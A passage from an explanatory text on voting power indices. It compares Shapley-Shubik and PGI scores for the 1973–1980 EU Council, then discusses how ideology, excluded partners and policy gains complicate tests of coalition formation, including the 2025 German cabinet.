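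Their comparison does not include the PGI, but the Council's rules show that it would make a different prediction. From 1973 to 1980 the Council had nine members and 58 votes, and a qualified majority needed 41. There were 25 minimal winning coalitions. Counting memberships in them, and pivotal orderings for the Shapley-Shubik index, gives these scores in percent:

| Member state | Votes | Shapley-Shubik | PGI |
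|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy, United Kingdom (each) | 10 | 17.9 | 13.8 |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 5 | 8.1 | 11.7 |
| Denmark, Ireland (each) | 3 | 5.7 | 9.0 |
| Luxembourg | 2 | 1.0 | 3.4 |

Belgium would get less than half as much as Germany if receipts followed the Shapley-Shubik index, and 85 percent as much if they followed the PGI. A regression that also accounted for needs could test which prediction fits better.

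Such a test would still face two difficulties. First, small states have more votes per inhabitant, and they may receive more money per inhabitant for reasons unrelated to voting. Second, the multi-year frameworks that now limit EU spending need unanimous agreement, and under unanimity both indices give every state the same power. An index calculated for majority voting would describe only the smaller decisions made within those limits.

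### Ideology, excluded partners and policy

Studies of real governments cannot hold other factors constant, as laboratory experiments can. The most obvious of these factors is ideology, which the indices ignore. A centrist party may govern often because many coalitions need it or because many parties can tolerate it, and its index score captures only the first reason. Even with the Banzhaf index added, Samoilova's model has a pseudo-R² of only 0.177, so seats and power leave most of what determines entry into government unexplained. She did not include ideological distance, which would show whether the index still helps explain entry among parties that could plausibly work together.

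Ruling out a party as a coalition partner can change which index seems to fit better. In the German government that took office in May 2025, the CDU/CSU held 63 percent of the coalition's seats and received 11 of the 18 cabinet posts (61 percent), including the chancellor. If all coalitions were possible, the PGI would give the CDU/CSU and the SPD equal power, and so half the posts each, while the Shapley-Shubik index would give the CDU/CSU 63 percent. If no party works with the AfD, the PGI gives the CDU/CSU 67 percent and the Shapley-Shubik index gives it 70 percent. The PGI is therefore the better predictor only if the AfD is excluded. The CDU/CSU's share of the coalition's seats predicts its share of posts well without any assumption about the AfD.

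Parties with high power scores are usually the ones that get to try to form a government, so the advantage of forming it is hard to separate from voting power. Chua and Felsenthal (2008), in *Do voting power considerations explain the formation of political coalitions?*, start their hypothesis with the party given this task and assume that it chooses the partners that maximise its influence, as defined by the Penrose measure. They therefore test which coalition this party would choose, rather than how often any party governs.

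Counting ministries also misses what parties gain in policy. A party that supports a minority government from outside in return for a law it wants is counted as getting nothing, both in Samoilova's data and in the studies of ministries. Another party may accept fewer ministries in exchange for a tax cut. An opposition party's favourite bill may still pass, and parties in government may have to vote for bills they dislike. To measure influence on policy, researchers would have to compare what each party wanted before the talks with what the government then did, and judge what would have happened without that party.
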